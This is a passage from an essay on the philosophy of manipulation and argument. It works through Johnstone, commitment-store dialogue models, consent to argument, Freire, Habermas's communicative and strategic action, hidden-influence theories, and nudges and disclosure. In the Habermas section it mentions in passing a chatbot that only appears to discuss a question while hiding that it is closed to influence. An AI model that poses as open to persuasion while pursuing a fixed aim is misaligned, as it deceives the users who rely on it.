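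Johnstone's arguer has a goal and accepts that he may have to abandon it. Foss and Griffin's speaker gives up more, because she does not try to change the other person at all, though she may do so anyway. In later joint work, Foss acknowledged that new perspectives can unsettle people, although she would not call this violence.

In 2009 Nina Lozano-Reich and Dana Cloud objected that invitational rhetoric assumes that oppressors and the oppressed share interests. They added that powerful people often use invitations to disarm the less powerful, especially invitations to give their own views without criticising anyone else's. For example, a company that has just cut wages might hold a listening session on those terms, when its employees would probably do better by arguing.

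The philosopher Trudy Govier defends argument more generally. In a passage quoted in Hundleby's *Aggression, Politeness and Abstract Adversaries* (2013), Govier says that presenting someone with an argument means attending to their mind in a non-manipulative way and honestly acknowledging that the two of you differ. This is true of arguments offered in good faith, but not of the arguments Breakey's Anna gave Bob, because she chose which facts to leave out.

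### A record of who changes

Philosophers of argument also developed a way to record which speaker makes concessions in a discussion. In 1970 the logician Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a "commitment store" for each speaker, a list of the statements that speaker is committed to. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe later used the idea in their theory of dialogue.

Walton finds an early version of arguing from the other person's commitments in Johnstone, who held that the only valid way to argue against a philosophical position is to start from its own presuppositions. In Walton's example, Bob praises communism and then argues that private enterprise should run the Post Office. Mary points out that these views seem to conflict. Her criticism relies entirely on Bob's commitments, so he has to withdraw one of them or explain why they are compatible. Arguing this way shows respect for what Bob thinks,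 but it can still be one-sided, since Mary has put no view of her own at risk.

A simple version of the model needs only three rules. When a speaker asserts a statement, it goes into the speaker's store, and if the listener concedes it, it goes into the listener's store too. When someone retracts a statement, it comes out of that person's store. Suppose Irving starts committed to two claims, that Tonya should stay ("Stay") and that moving would leave her worse off ("Worse off"). Tonya is committed to going ("Go") and to the claim that the new job is secure ("Secure"). In the first version of their conversation, both are willing to retract.

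| Move | Irving's store afterwards | Tonya's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Stay, Worse off | Go, Secure |
| Irving points out that rents are twice as high there, and Tonya concedes it | Stay, Worse off, Rents | Go, Secure, Rents |
| Tonya answers that her new salary more than covers the rent. Irving concedes this and retracts "Worse off" | Stay, Rents, Salary | Go, Secure, Rents, Salary |
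| Irving points out that the firm has laid off a third of its staff. Tonya concedes this and retracts "Secure" | Stay, Rents, Salary, Layoffs | Go, Rents, Salary, Layoffs |
| Tonya answers that her present employer will take her back within a year. Irving concedes this and retracts "Stay" | Rents, Salary, Layoffs, Return | Go, Rents, Salary, Layoffs, Return |

Tonya still plans to go, but she now has a more accurate idea of the risk. Irving has given up both of his original claims.

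In the second version, Irving and Tonya make the same points and concede the same facts, but Irving never retracts anything. So if C(n) is his store after move n, C(n) is always a subset of C(n+1). He ends up with "Stay", "Worse off" and all four facts. Tonya's store is the same at every step as in the first version. He has led her to give up a belief about the job, but he has kept both of his claims and only learned two facts from her.

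Even this does not prove that Irving is closed to influence, since he might have had other reasons for wanting her to stay that she never addressed. An advocate who will never change sides could leave the same record. It also wouldn't help Tonya if Irving retracted too freely, because if he dropped a claim whenever she challenged it and picked it up again the next day, she could never hold him to anything.

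Most people would call the second Irving stubborn rather than manipulative, since he told Tonya the truth and left the decision to her. He would seem more manipulative if he also sulked, but sulking adds no statement to anyone's store. The stores also record what people say, which may differ from what they think or want. Irving could say that he no longer thinks Tonya should stay, but keep trying to get her to stay. He would then resemble the canvasser who pretends to learn from voters, and the record of the conversation would look bilateral.

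### Should people ask before they argue?

Johnstone and Ehninger thought that an arguer, unlike someone who uses compulsion, respects the listener's freedom. Stevens and Casey, in *Asking before Arguing?*, give a reason to doubt this. People cannot simply choose what to believe. A patient who expects an operation to hurt cannot decide to expect that it won't. Once someone understands what looks like a good reason, it affects her beliefs whether she likes it or not, and the change may spread to other beliefs. The arguer chooses what to say, to whom and when, and the listener has often taken in the argument before she can decide whether she wants to hear it.

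Ehninger had approvingly described something similar in a 1968 essay that Golden discusses. He wrote that a valid argument must make an opponent change his position out of necessity rather than choice, though the opponent must also know what he is changing and why. For Stevens and Casey, argument may threaten autonomy because of that necessity. They understand autonomy as the right to govern one's life by one's own assessment of one's reasons. Some people have good reasons not to hear evidence. For example, a woman may not want to know that her husband is unfaithful if the laws of her country won't let her leave him.

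Making both people vulnerable does not remove the worry about consent. If Irving is as exposed to Tonya's reasons as she is to his, their argument is fairer, but neither of them has agreed to it. Similarly, it matters whether two boxers agreed to fight, even if they run similar risks.

Johnstone's partial answer, on Goodwin's reading, was that an argument changes someone's mind only if she persuades herself by thinking the matter through. She may not be able to choose her conclusion, but she can check the facts, look for counterarguments or ask somebody else. Stevens and Casey agree that people have this indirect control over their beliefs, but add that an unexpected argument can disrupt it by supplying what a person was trying to avoid.

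Stevens and Casey reject a general rule that speakers must ask permission before trying to influence someone. Anyone who asks "May I tell you why you should leave him?" has already revealed a conclusion and begun to influence the listener. The speaker would therefore need consent to ask for consent, and since stories, opinions and explanations influence people too, nobody could say anything.

They think consent is usually unnecessary because an argument contains its own warning, which they call due notice. Someone who argues openly presents what she says as a reason, and everyone knows that reasons can be bad. This strengthens her influence in one way, because she invites the listener to approve of the change in his beliefs as well as undergo it. But it also prompts him to examine the reason before accepting it, whereas a story may change his mind just as much without prompting him to examine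 anything.

The warning doesn't always work. As Govier observed, a speaker can pass off a disputed claim as settled by explaining it instead of arguing for it. If Irving explains why Tonya's friends are so angry with her, she may forget to ask whether they are angry at all. People are also less critical of arguments for what they already believe.

The listener's state also matters. Stevens and Casey imagine a man discussing with a friend whether his elderly mother should move into a retirement home. He can weigh the friend's arguments over a relaxed dinner, but he may not be able to just after his mother has gone into hospital, with anxious relatives all around. The subject can matter just as much. An argument about God's existence may mean far more to a believer tormented by doubt than to a comfortable agnostic. In cases like these, they think the arguer should normally ask before starting.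 They also think people should generally stop when a listener says she does not want to hear an argument, unless there is a strong moral reason to go on, such as danger to someone else.

This puts them at odds with pragma-dialectics, an influential theory of argument by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. Its rules, like Habermas's rules of discourse, let people challenge any claim. They also require anyone who makes a claim to defend it if asked. Stevens and Casey accept that such rules are good for testing claims, but think they don't address what arguments can do to the people involved.

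Someone can consent to one-sided influence, or refuse influence from a person who is open to persuasion. If a smoker asks his doctor to argue him out of the habit, her influence may be entirely one-sided, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. The person in Noggle's example who keeps offering unwanted arguments may be willing to change his own mind. Stevens and Casey can say that he is wrong to ignore a refusal to hear any more, without calling him a manipulator.

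## Freire and Habermas: dialogue against hidden strategy (1968–1984)

The theorists of argument mostly imagined two people who were both free to leave. Paulo Freire (1921–1997) and Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) wrote about whole societies, in which one side may own the land or run the government. Freire was a Brazilian educator who organised literacy classes for poor adults, and Habermas was a German philosopher and social theorist. Both worried about influence that only looks like dialogue.

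### What Freire wanted leaders to learn

Freire wrote *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* in 1968, and an English translation came out in 1970. He argues that rulers who want to keep their power have to act antidialogically. They conquer people by imposing their own aims on them, and they divide them, for example by favouring certain union representatives. They practise cultural invasion, in which outsiders teach people to see their own lives as the outsiders do and to feel inferior. They also manipulate people. The dialogical counterparts of these four methods are, respectively, cooperation, unity, cultural synthesis and organization.

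Freire thinks rulers need manipulation only once ordinary people begin to take part in politics, because until then rulers can simply suppress them. In his account, manipulation works partly through myths, such as the idea that a street vendor is as much an entrepreneur as the owner of a large factory. It also works through pacts between the classes, which can look like dialogue even though the elite has already decided their purpose. He even counts welfare programmes as manipulation, because they distract people from the causes of their poverty. That seems too broad, since a free clinic can be useful and honestly meant without addressing those causes.

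Freire says that rulers think about the people, so as to dominate them more efficiently, but never think with them. Buber's propagandist studied people in much the same way, and Freire sounds like Buber when he writes that domination turns a "thou" into a mere "it".

Much of this is a warning to revolutionaries, who Freire feared would copy their enemies' methods. Some of them wanted to rely on slogans at first and begin a dialogue after taking power. He answered that people learn dialogue by taking part in it, just as they learn to swim in water and not in a library. His answer reflects a principle that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paulo Freire* lists among his main theses, that oppressed people will really change their circumstances only if their actions are consistent with their goal. Leaders who deceive people to free them violate this principle.

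Freire holds that leaders must be willing to learn how the people they lead see the world, including their hopes, doubts and religious beliefs and what they think of the leaders. He also asks for humility, and holds that someone closed to other people's contributions cannot enter into dialogue with them. He expects the learning to change the leaders, and gives the example of Che Guevara, who worked as a doctor among the peasants of Cuba's Sierra Maestra during the guerrilla war. Guevara wrote that daily contact with the peasants convinced the guerrillas that Cuban life had to change completely, and made the idea of land reform clear to them.

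Dialogical leaders may still have definite aims. Suppose some workers want only higher wages, while their leaders think that workers should own their own labour. The leaders could campaign for wages alone, or dismiss the wage demand and campaign for ownership. Freire rejects both options. He wants the leaders to support the wage demand and also to ask the workers what it means that they have to sell their labour at all.

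This is a real discussion only if the workers might answer that they would rather just have the wages. Freire doesn't seem to expect that answer, since he writes that the discussion will make clear that higher wages are not a full solution. He also tells leaders to mistrust the "oppressor" that oppressed people carry inside them, which gives leaders a ready explanation for any disagreement. Participants in training courses sometimes asked the coordinator, with some irritation, where he was steering them. Freire thought they were used to steering other people and assumed the coordinator was doing the same. He may have been right, but he was reasoning like a therapist who treats every denial as further proof.

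Freire also limits dialogue to people on the same side. He thinks it is impossible between oppressors and oppressed as classes, and that revolutionaries in power have a duty to repress attempts to restore the old order. His demand for openness therefore covers a leader's dealings with her followers but not with her opponents, whom she may be more tempted to manipulate.

### Three claims and a yes or no

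Habermas wanted a standard that applied to opponents too, and he looked for it in speech itself. His main work on the subject is *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Suppose Dennis, who works at a bank, tells Ruth, a customer, that she should move her savings into a certain fund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that, for Habermas, anyone who says something like this makes three "validity claims" at once. Dennis claims that the facts he relies on are true, such as that the fund will probably earn more than a savings account. He also claims that it is right for him to advise her, given his job and the norms they share, and that he is sincere.

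Ruth can challenge him on each point. She might say that the fund's fees will cancel out the gains, that someone on commission shouldn't be giving advice, or that he would never put his own money into it. By making these claims, Dennis has implicitly guaranteed that he could give good reasons for them if she asked. She is free to answer yes or no. If she says yes because she accepts his claims, they have reached an understanding.

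Habermas never really proves that there are exactly three such claims. Andreas Dorschel points out that people can also reject a remark for its volume or style. For most purposes this doesn't matter much, because Ruth's freedom to say no is more important than the number of grounds she can give.

Habermas calls action communicative when people coordinate what they do by reaching understandings of this kind, and strategic when someone tries to get a result by influencing other people. According to a lecture published by ATLAS.ti, a research software company, strategic actors pursue their goals with or without the other person's consent.

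Habermas accepts that all action has some purpose, including communicative action. Dennis can badly want to keep his job and still act communicatively, as long as he tries to keep it only by giving customers advice that they have good reason to accept.

### A seller who poses as an adviser

Strategic action can be open or concealed. It is open if Dennis says that he is selling the fund and offers Ruth $200 to sign by Friday. Tufts University's introduction to Habermas gives threats and payments as similar examples. Strategic action is concealed if Dennis appears to be acting communicatively when he isn't.

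Habermas further divides concealed strategic action by whether the person knows what he is doing. Gross (2010) quotes his 1982 definitions in *Systematically Distorted Communication*. In manipulation, at least one person deceives the others about not meeting the conditions of communicative action. In systematically distorted communication, at least one person deceives himself about acting strategically.

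| Kind of action | What Dennis does | What Ruth thinks he is doing | What Dennis thinks he is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative | Recommends the fund, gives his reasons, and drops the idea when Ruth shows that the fees are too high | Advising | Advising |
| Open strategic | Says that he is selling the fund and offers her $200 to sign by Friday | Selling | Selling |
| Manipulation | Calls himself an independent adviser and hides his commission | Advising | Selling |
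| Systematically distorted communication | Recommends the fund to nearly everyone, after years of bonuses and sales training, and believes that he judges each case on its merits | Advising | Advising |

In the last row, Dennis misleads both himself and Ruth. She may find him harder to resist than the liar because he believes what he says and has no lie to let slip.

On this account, a manipulator hides that he is closed to influence. Dennis the liar lets Ruth think that a good objection would change his advice, when it would only change his sales pitch. The canvasser who pretends to learn from voters does the same, and so might a chatbot that only appears to discuss a question. For Habermas, being closed is not manipulative in itself, so someone who opposes others openly, like Mr Collins, is not a manipulator. Habermas would also class Irving's sulking as open strategic action, as long as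 Tonya can see what he is doing, so people who call it manipulative need a wider definition than his.

Habermas also argues that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. Most commentators think he failed to prove this for strategic action in general. The claim is much more plausible for concealed strategic action, since Dennis can pose as an adviser only because people who offer advice usually mean to advise.

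### People who deceive themselves

Gross gives a real example close to the last row of the table. Drug companies' promotions bias what American doctors prescribe without the doctors noticing. A more disturbing example comes from Victor Klemperer, a German scholar and rabbi's son who survived the Nazi period and wrote about its language. Near the end of the war he met a pharmacist who opposed the war and disliked Hitler's arrogance towards other nations, because her grandmother was Lithuanian. Yet she thought Hitler might be right about the Jews, whom she had always avoided. After an air raid that night, she suddenly said that it was a Jewish war after all.

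The pharmacist was certainly mistaken, and she may have deceived herself, but it is hard to see her as acting strategically. She was repeating the regime's propaganda and had nothing to gain by it. Gross answers that people in her position have let a government or some other interest control what they say. Habermas's definition fits Dennis better, because he earns bonuses from his mistake.

The idea also raises the problem that Freire had with the people on training courses. If Dennis sincerely denies that he is selling, somebody else has to claim to understand him better than he understands himself. Habermas took psychoanalysis as his model for this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the example of women who come to believe, falsely, that natural laws make an unequal marriage the best they can hope for. A critic would help them see that other people benefit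 from this belief.

Thomas McCarthy, who translated Habermas, objected that societies are not much like patients, because politics has no precise equivalent to a suffering person who spends years working through her resistance with an analyst. The objection is fair, but outsiders don't always need to psychoanalyse anyone. They could check whether Dennis's recommendations follow his customers' needs or his bonuses, and show him the figures.

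### Who may speak, question and object

When people dispute a claim and everyday talk can't settle it, Habermas thinks they have to move to what he calls discourse, in which they try to convince each other with reasons. He borrowed a sample of its rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
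3. Nobody may use coercion, whether internal or external, to stop anyone from exercising these rights.

These conditions are symmetrical because everyone has the same rights. Participants must also assert only what they believe, and give reasons on request or explain why they won't. The only force left should be what Habermas calls the "unforced force of the better argument". Under these rules, Ruth could ask how the bank pays Dennis, bring up a cheaper fund, or say she is frightened of losing money. Dennis could not hurry her or make her feel stupid for asking. Habermas had earlier called communication free from domination the "ideal speech situation", which *Between Emancipation and Domination* (Susen, 2009) treats as the opposite of systematically distorted communication.

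Habermas identifies such rules by looking for statements that defeat themselves. "It is raining but I don't believe it" is one, because people who assert something present it as what they believe. It would be similarly odd for Dennis to say, "Ruth and I talked it over and agreed, though I didn't let her speak."

Like Johnstone's 1981 principle, the rules protect Ruth's chance to persuade Dennis, but they cannot make him open to persuasion. Habermas relies on the purpose of discourse for that, since participants should be looking for the truth together, but Ruth may have no way to check that Dennis is.

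### Is comforting someone strategic?

Habermas tied his distinction between communicative and strategic action to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's earlier distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts. An illocutionary act is something a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or promising. A perlocutionary act is something the speaker brings about by saying it, such as convincing or frightening the listener. Habermas associated illocutionary aims with communicative action and perlocutionary aims with strategic action. In 1981 he described communicative action as action in which all participants pursue only illocutionary aims.

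This description makes much ordinary kindness look suspect. A nurse who tells a patient that most people go home the next day wants to calm him as well as inform him. In *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit*, Plot (2009) accuses Habermas of strategically choosing only examples of harmful perlocutionary effects, such as frightening, misleading and humiliating people, although Austin's category also covers consoling and encouraging them.

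Habermas later relaxed the definition. By 1986 he allowed people to seek further effects through an understanding they had already reached, provided they had sought it "without reservation". The nurse meets this condition, since she tells the patient something true and he becomes calmer because he believes it. Habermas also held that speakers can always reveal their illocutionary aims. The nurse could reveal her further aim too, since telling the patient that she doesn't want him to worry would do no harm. If Dennis told Ruth that he was recommending the fund for the commission, he would probably lose the sale. The wife planning a surprise party can't reveal her aim either, so Habermas would presumably have to call her a manipulator, though a forgivable one.

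Politics is a harder case because, as Plot points out, reaching an understanding with voters is both an end and a means for a democratic politician. She wants them to share her view of what the town needs, and she also wants them to elect her. Habermas insisted on classifying each action as strategic or communicative, according to the attitude of the people involved. The sociologist Hans Joas replied that every social activity has aspects of both. Joas seems right about politicians, but his point doesn't make the distinction useless. One can still ask whether a candidate with mixed motives hides anything from voters in order to win.

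### Haggling in the open

Ruth might also bargain by saying she will move her savings only if the bank waives its fee, and Dennis might offer to halve it. Both are acting strategically, and neither is wronging the other. Habermas can accept this, because he doesn't count open strategic action as manipulation. But he assumed that strategic actors are out for themselves and cooperate only as far as it suits them. Several critics, including Joseph Heath, have answered that strategic action need not be selfish. Someone buying blankets for a refugee charity, for example, may haggle as hard as any trader.

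In 1973 Habermas treated compromise as a second best, for when people cannot find norms that serve everyone's interests. His later work suggests a better defence of bargaining. By 1992 he held that a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discourse. One can apply this principle to the rules of a negotiation instead of to each offer. A union and an employer could then each push for the wage that suits them, under labour laws that both could accept in a fair discussion. Ethical Politics' *The Roots of Critical Theory* similarly describes legal relations as setting aside areas for strategic action.

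This defence also explains why openness is not enough to make bargaining fair. An employer who hides nothing might still offer starvation wages to people who have no other way to earn a living. He would not be manipulating them, but they would hardly agree to rules that allow such offers.

### Conversations that fall short

No real conversation follows all of Habermas's rules. People run out of time, and some are shy, tired or afraid of the boss. Habermas replies that the rules are assumptions people have to make when they argue, not descriptions of how they behave. When Ruth asks Dennis for his reasons, she has to assume he will answer honestly. If he then lies, she can criticise him by a standard he appeared to accept.

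Habermas had used an ideal in this way since 1962, when he published a history of public debate in Europe that discussed the coffee houses and salons of the eighteenth century at length. In theory any literate person could join in, regardless of rank, but nearly all the participants were educated men with property. Habermas later admitted that he had neglected the public life of poorer people, but he still thought the ideal worth keeping.

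The philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose criticism Plot summarises, thought that the ideal could exclude people. If everyone agrees to disregard status, those who start with a disadvantage may find it hard to get that disadvantage discussed. A manager who opens a meeting by saying that everyone is equal can still fire the employees there. Habermas's third rule forbids coercion, but the employees may keep quiet even if the manager never threatens them.

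Plot also considers the goal of universal agreement both unrealistic and undesirable. He thinks democracies need provisional majorities and open conflict. Habermas did loosen the connection between understanding people and agreeing with them in the late 1990s, when he distinguished a weak form of communicative action from a strong one. In the strong form, people act on shared norms. In the weak form, they only need to accept what the other person tells them about how things are. If Tonya tells Irving that she is taking the job because she wants to live by the sea, he can believe her and plan around it, even if he thinks it a poor reason for moving. On this view, two people can deal honestly with each other while keeping their original aims.

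## Is hidden influence the mark of manipulation? (1980–2026)

For Habermas, a manipulator hides what kind of conversation he is having. Dennis at the bank appears to be giving advice when he is selling. Around the time Habermas was developing this view, two political theorists made hiding part of the definition of manipulation, and many people who write about online manipulation still do. If they are right, the manipulator's advantage is that he knows something the target doesn't, and he would lose that advantage by telling her.

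### From Goodin and Ware to online platforms

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin defined manipulation as exercising power over people deceptively and against their "putative will". *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) explains that a person's putative will is what she would have decided without the interference. Suppose a voter means to support a new tram line. The mayor, who prefers a road, tells her that the tram would cost twice as much as it really would, and she changes her mind. On Goodin's definition, the mayor has manipulated her because he deceived her and moved her away from her own decision.

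In 1981 Alan Ware gave four conditions for manipulation, none of which requires a lie. The mayor must change what the voter chooses, or her values or reasons. He must do it by restricting her alternatives or "structuring" them, for example by withholding information. She must not know or understand how he is affecting her choice. And he must be in a position where we would normally hold him responsible for the results. A mayor who leaves the tram out of the leaflet about transport plans could meet all four, since the voter may know who wrote the leaflet without knowing what he left out.

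Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, write that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They worry about websites and apps that learn people's weaknesses and adjust what each person sees. Such practices can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy.

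They illustrate the difference with someone who loves martinis but thinks she shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her without manipulating her, because she can see what they are doing and resist or give in. If her friends instead secretly agree to post articles about how fattening alcohol is, knowing that she worries about her weight, they do manipulate her, even though she ends up doing what she thought best. This second case leads the writers to drop Goodin's condition that manipulation must go against the target's will.

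The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say exactly what must not be hidden. Governments put gruesome pictures on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology that makes them work. Susser and his co-authors answer that smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print them so that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be hidden, because the smokers' guess would be wrong.

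That is a sensible answer, but it changes what has to be hidden. The smoker in the second case can see the pictures and feel the disgust. She just doesn't know who wanted them there and why.

### What there is to hide

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that a manipulator might hide his intentions, the process of influence or the outcome he is aiming for. He might also hide his interest in the outcome. Suppose the manager of a cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level so that people will buy more of it. He hides the influence itself if diners assume that the food is in no particular order. If he puts up a notice saying that he placed the fruit there to encourage them to eat it, they know about the influence, but perhaps not about the mechanism, which is that people tend to take whatever they see first. He hides his intention if the notice says that he cares about their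 health when he only wants to get rid of some old bananas. He hides an interest if a supplier pays him for every apple he sells and he doesn't disclose it, even if he sincerely cares about diners' health.

A hidden mechanism is usually the least worrying of these, because people seldom know how anything influences them. Someone who accepts a sound argument, for example, couldn't describe the mental processes that led her to accept it. A hidden interest matters more in some relationships than in others. A shopper who doesn't tell an antique dealer how badly she wants a lamp is only bargaining, but Ruth needed to know about Dennis's commission because he was posing as an independent adviser.

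Radim Belohrad thinks a manipulator has to hide his intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. This fits Shakespeare's Iago well. Othello knows that Iago is influencing what he thinks of his wife, but he believes Iago is his friend.

Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, sets a weaker requirement, that manipulators try to change what someone does or wants by methods that make their intentions obscure and deniable. One of his examples is a lobbying group that prints its marketing material to look like a utility bill so that people will pay attention to it. A recipient may guess at once why the envelope looks like that, but the lobbyists can say that they wanted a plain design. Deniability explains why it can be so hard to complain about manipulation even after seeing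 through it, which Belohrad's view leaves unexplained. For example, Irving can sulk for a week and say that he is tired whenever Tonya brings it up.

Neither version covers the teenager who nags for a phone, since he neither hides what he wants nor could plausibly deny it.

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, criticises Belohrad's further conclusion that all manipulation is deception. Belohrad reasons that manipulators hide their intentions, and that hiding them gives other people false beliefs. Cohen replies that withholding information from someone deceives him only if he has been promised it, clearly expects it or is dealing with a professional who has to provide it. People don't normally owe each other an account of their motives, and Cohen thinks a general duty to give one would violate their privacy and dignity.

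In Cohen's main example, Nicole is about to buy a shelf when she thinks of her neighbour Isaac, who used to be proud of his carpentry but has felt worthless since a stroke left him slightly disabled. She knocks on his door and says she really needs a shelf, and he offers to take measurements before she can finish the sentence. Cohen says Nicole manipulates Isaac by playing on his pride and his fondness for her, but doesn't deceive him, because she does need a shelf.

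This is debatable, since Nicole knows Isaac will think he is helping her when she is really helping him. Whether or not that counts as deception, she hides her purpose from him. But she would presumably drop the plan if he said he was sick of carpentry, so she is open to his influence. Anyone who agrees that she manipulates him has to explain why without saying that he couldn't have changed her mind.

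### Could the influencer say it aloud?

Another approach is to ask what the influencer could tell people without defeating their own aim. Kant proposed a test like this for politics in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. For example, a government that intends to break its treaties whenever convenient cannot say so, because nobody would sign a treaty with it again.

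In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, adopted a similar principle from the philosopher John Rawls. They held that a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan easily meets this standard. An employer can say that many people want to save but never get round to filling in the form, and that anyone who would rather have the money now can opt out. Thaler and Sunstein were inclined to reject subliminal advertising even if a government announced it beforehand, because people could not see it happening and so could not monitor it.

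The subliminal case shows that announcing a method differs from announcing each use of it. The philosopher Luc Bovens drew this distinction in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009). An employer discloses the type of nudge if it writes in the staff handbook that it sometimes uses default options to steer people towards saving. To disclose each use, it would have to put a note next to the ticked box on the pension form explaining that it ticked the box because most people leave such boxes unchanged.

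Bovens thought that nudges tend to work best when people are unaware of them, so notes of this kind could defeat their purpose. As a compromise, he suggested that a watchful person should be able to spot each nudge for herself. A diner in a cafeteria can do this by noticing that the apples are in front of her and the cake is on the bottom shelf, but she can't spot an image that flashes past too quickly to see.

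Korsgaard's householder could announce in advance that she lies to murderers, but she could not tell the one at her door that she was lying to him now. Her lie is therefore public by the looser standard but secret by the stricter one. A con man could hardly defend himself by saying that he had once published an article on how con men work. A general announcement seems to be enough only when people have a real chance to act on it, as the employee does when she reads the handbook before filling in the form.

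Dowding and Oprea (2024) also use disclosure as a test, but to measure how manipulative an influence is. This seems better than using it to sort influences into manipulative and non-manipulative, because disclosure can weaken an influence only a little.

Some defenders of nudges say this concern is unnecessary because people will be influenced whatever anyone does. Something has to be at eye level, and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He notices that one of them is a rival for the same job, and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for using it to get rid of a rival. Similarly, the fact that something had to go on the shelf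 doesn't excuse the manager with the old bananas.

Kant held that a policy that has to stay secret is unjust, but he knew that a policy someone can announce may be unjust too, because a person with overwhelming power has no need to hide what he is doing. A boss, for example, loses nothing by letting it be known that he makes life unpleasant for anyone who takes a holiday in August.

### Nagging and guilt in plain sight

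The same is true of much milder pressure. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, repeats an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip. Mike's aim and method are obvious, but Barnhill and Klenk both count this as manipulation. Nagging and peer pressure are just as obvious. A teenager whose friends urge him to smoke knows exactly what they want him to do.

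Noggle retells a stranger case from Joel Rudinow's 1978 article on manipulation. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he comes back with some policemen, who have talked him down and want him kept in overnight, and the clinic admits him. Rudinow thinks Smith manipulated both the policemen, who were fooled into thinking he might kill himself, and the admitting officer, who had heard the entire plan beforehand.

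People who define manipulation as hidden influence can deny that these are cases of manipulation. Susser and colleagues would say that if Janice can't resist the guilt, Mike has coerced her, and if she can resist it but doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons. Belohrad also classes open pressure as coercion.

Cohen gives several reasons to doubt that open influence of this kind is coercion. We normally excuse people for what they do under coercion, so if open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful husband could escape all blame by proving that his lover had made her intentions clear. Openness also usually gives the target more control over the influence. So if Mike's guilt trip coerces Janice when she can see what he is doing, it should coerce her even more when she can't, and hardly anything would count as manipulation.

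This is convincing about coercion, but it leaves open the other possibility, that Janice gave in to a bad reason. Yet her parents' fear is a real consideration, and a loving daughter might reasonably give it some weight. It seems wrong, though, for Mike to keep pressing on it after she has understood it.

Some of the cases are less open than they look. Cohen says that drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives, and that doctors know exactly what the representatives want but respond to the attention anyway. Yet Gross reported that promotions change what doctors prescribe without the doctors noticing. A doctor can know what the representative is trying to do and be wrong about whether it is working. Jongepier and Klenk suggest a similar defence of the hidden-influence view, that someone enthralled by a first date may know in one sense that he is being manipulated, but not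 in another. The defence works quite well for the doctor but badly for Janice, who knows both that Mike wants her to feel guilty and that she does.

Belohrad also replies that what matters is whether the manipulator could be explicit about his intentions, not whether the target happens to see through them. Cohen answers with open-label placebos, which are pills that doctors tell patients contain no drug. There is growing evidence that they can still help. This shows that an influence can survive full disclosure, but it is an odd example of manipulation, because the patient knows what the pill is and chooses to take it. Mike is a better example. He could tell Janice that he was trying to make her feel guilty because he thought she should, and she might feel no less guilty.

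### Is it manipulation if the target notices?

Klenk objects to the hidden-influence view without relying on intuitions about guilt trips. Suppose a car salesman tells a customer to imagine what her colleagues will think when they see her in the more expensive model. On the hidden-influence view, he has manipulated her if she doesn't notice that he is playing on her pride, but not if she does, even though he does the same thing in both cases. Klenk thinks this makes manipulation depend too much on the target and on luck. The view might also suggest that the customer has failed in a duty to look out for herself, and that governments should educate customers instead of restraining salesmen.

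The objection is weaker than it looks. If a shopkeeper spots a forged banknote, the forger has not cheated her, but he has tried to, and nobody blames shopkeepers for the forgeries they miss. Someone who holds the hidden-influence view can likewise say that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed, and that he can be blamed for trying. Klenk considers a version of the view that counts attempts, and replies that some supporters of the hidden-influence view have rejected that version. But they only deny that a failed attempt is manipulation. They can still condemn the attempt, and they use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that one should expect to succeed in manipulating people.

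There are also many hidden influences that hardly anyone would call manipulation. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation. She affects the patient, who doesn't notice, but she isn't trying to hide anything. Requiring that the influencer intend to stay hidden would exclude her, but not a man in one of Cohen's examples, who wakes up in a bad mood. When a passer-by asks him whether this street leads to the market, he says he has no idea, though he knows it does, because he is afraid of a follow-up question. He has lied and kept his reason to himself, and the passer-by walks on as he wanted. Cohen thinks the man has not manipulated anyone, because he only wants the passer-by to go away and hasn't tried to work on his feelings or weaknesses or to use him in some scheme.

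### Disclosure as a technique

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that telling people more can do harm, which suggests that hiding things is not the whole problem. He starts from a claim by another philosopher, Hao Wang, about the FICO credit score, which more than 90% of American lenders use. Anyone can find out what kinds of information go into the score, including whether people pay their bills on time. Wang thinks publishing this leads borrowers to treat the lenders' standards as natural and objective, so they concentrate on improving their scores and stop asking whether the system is fair, which suits the lenders.

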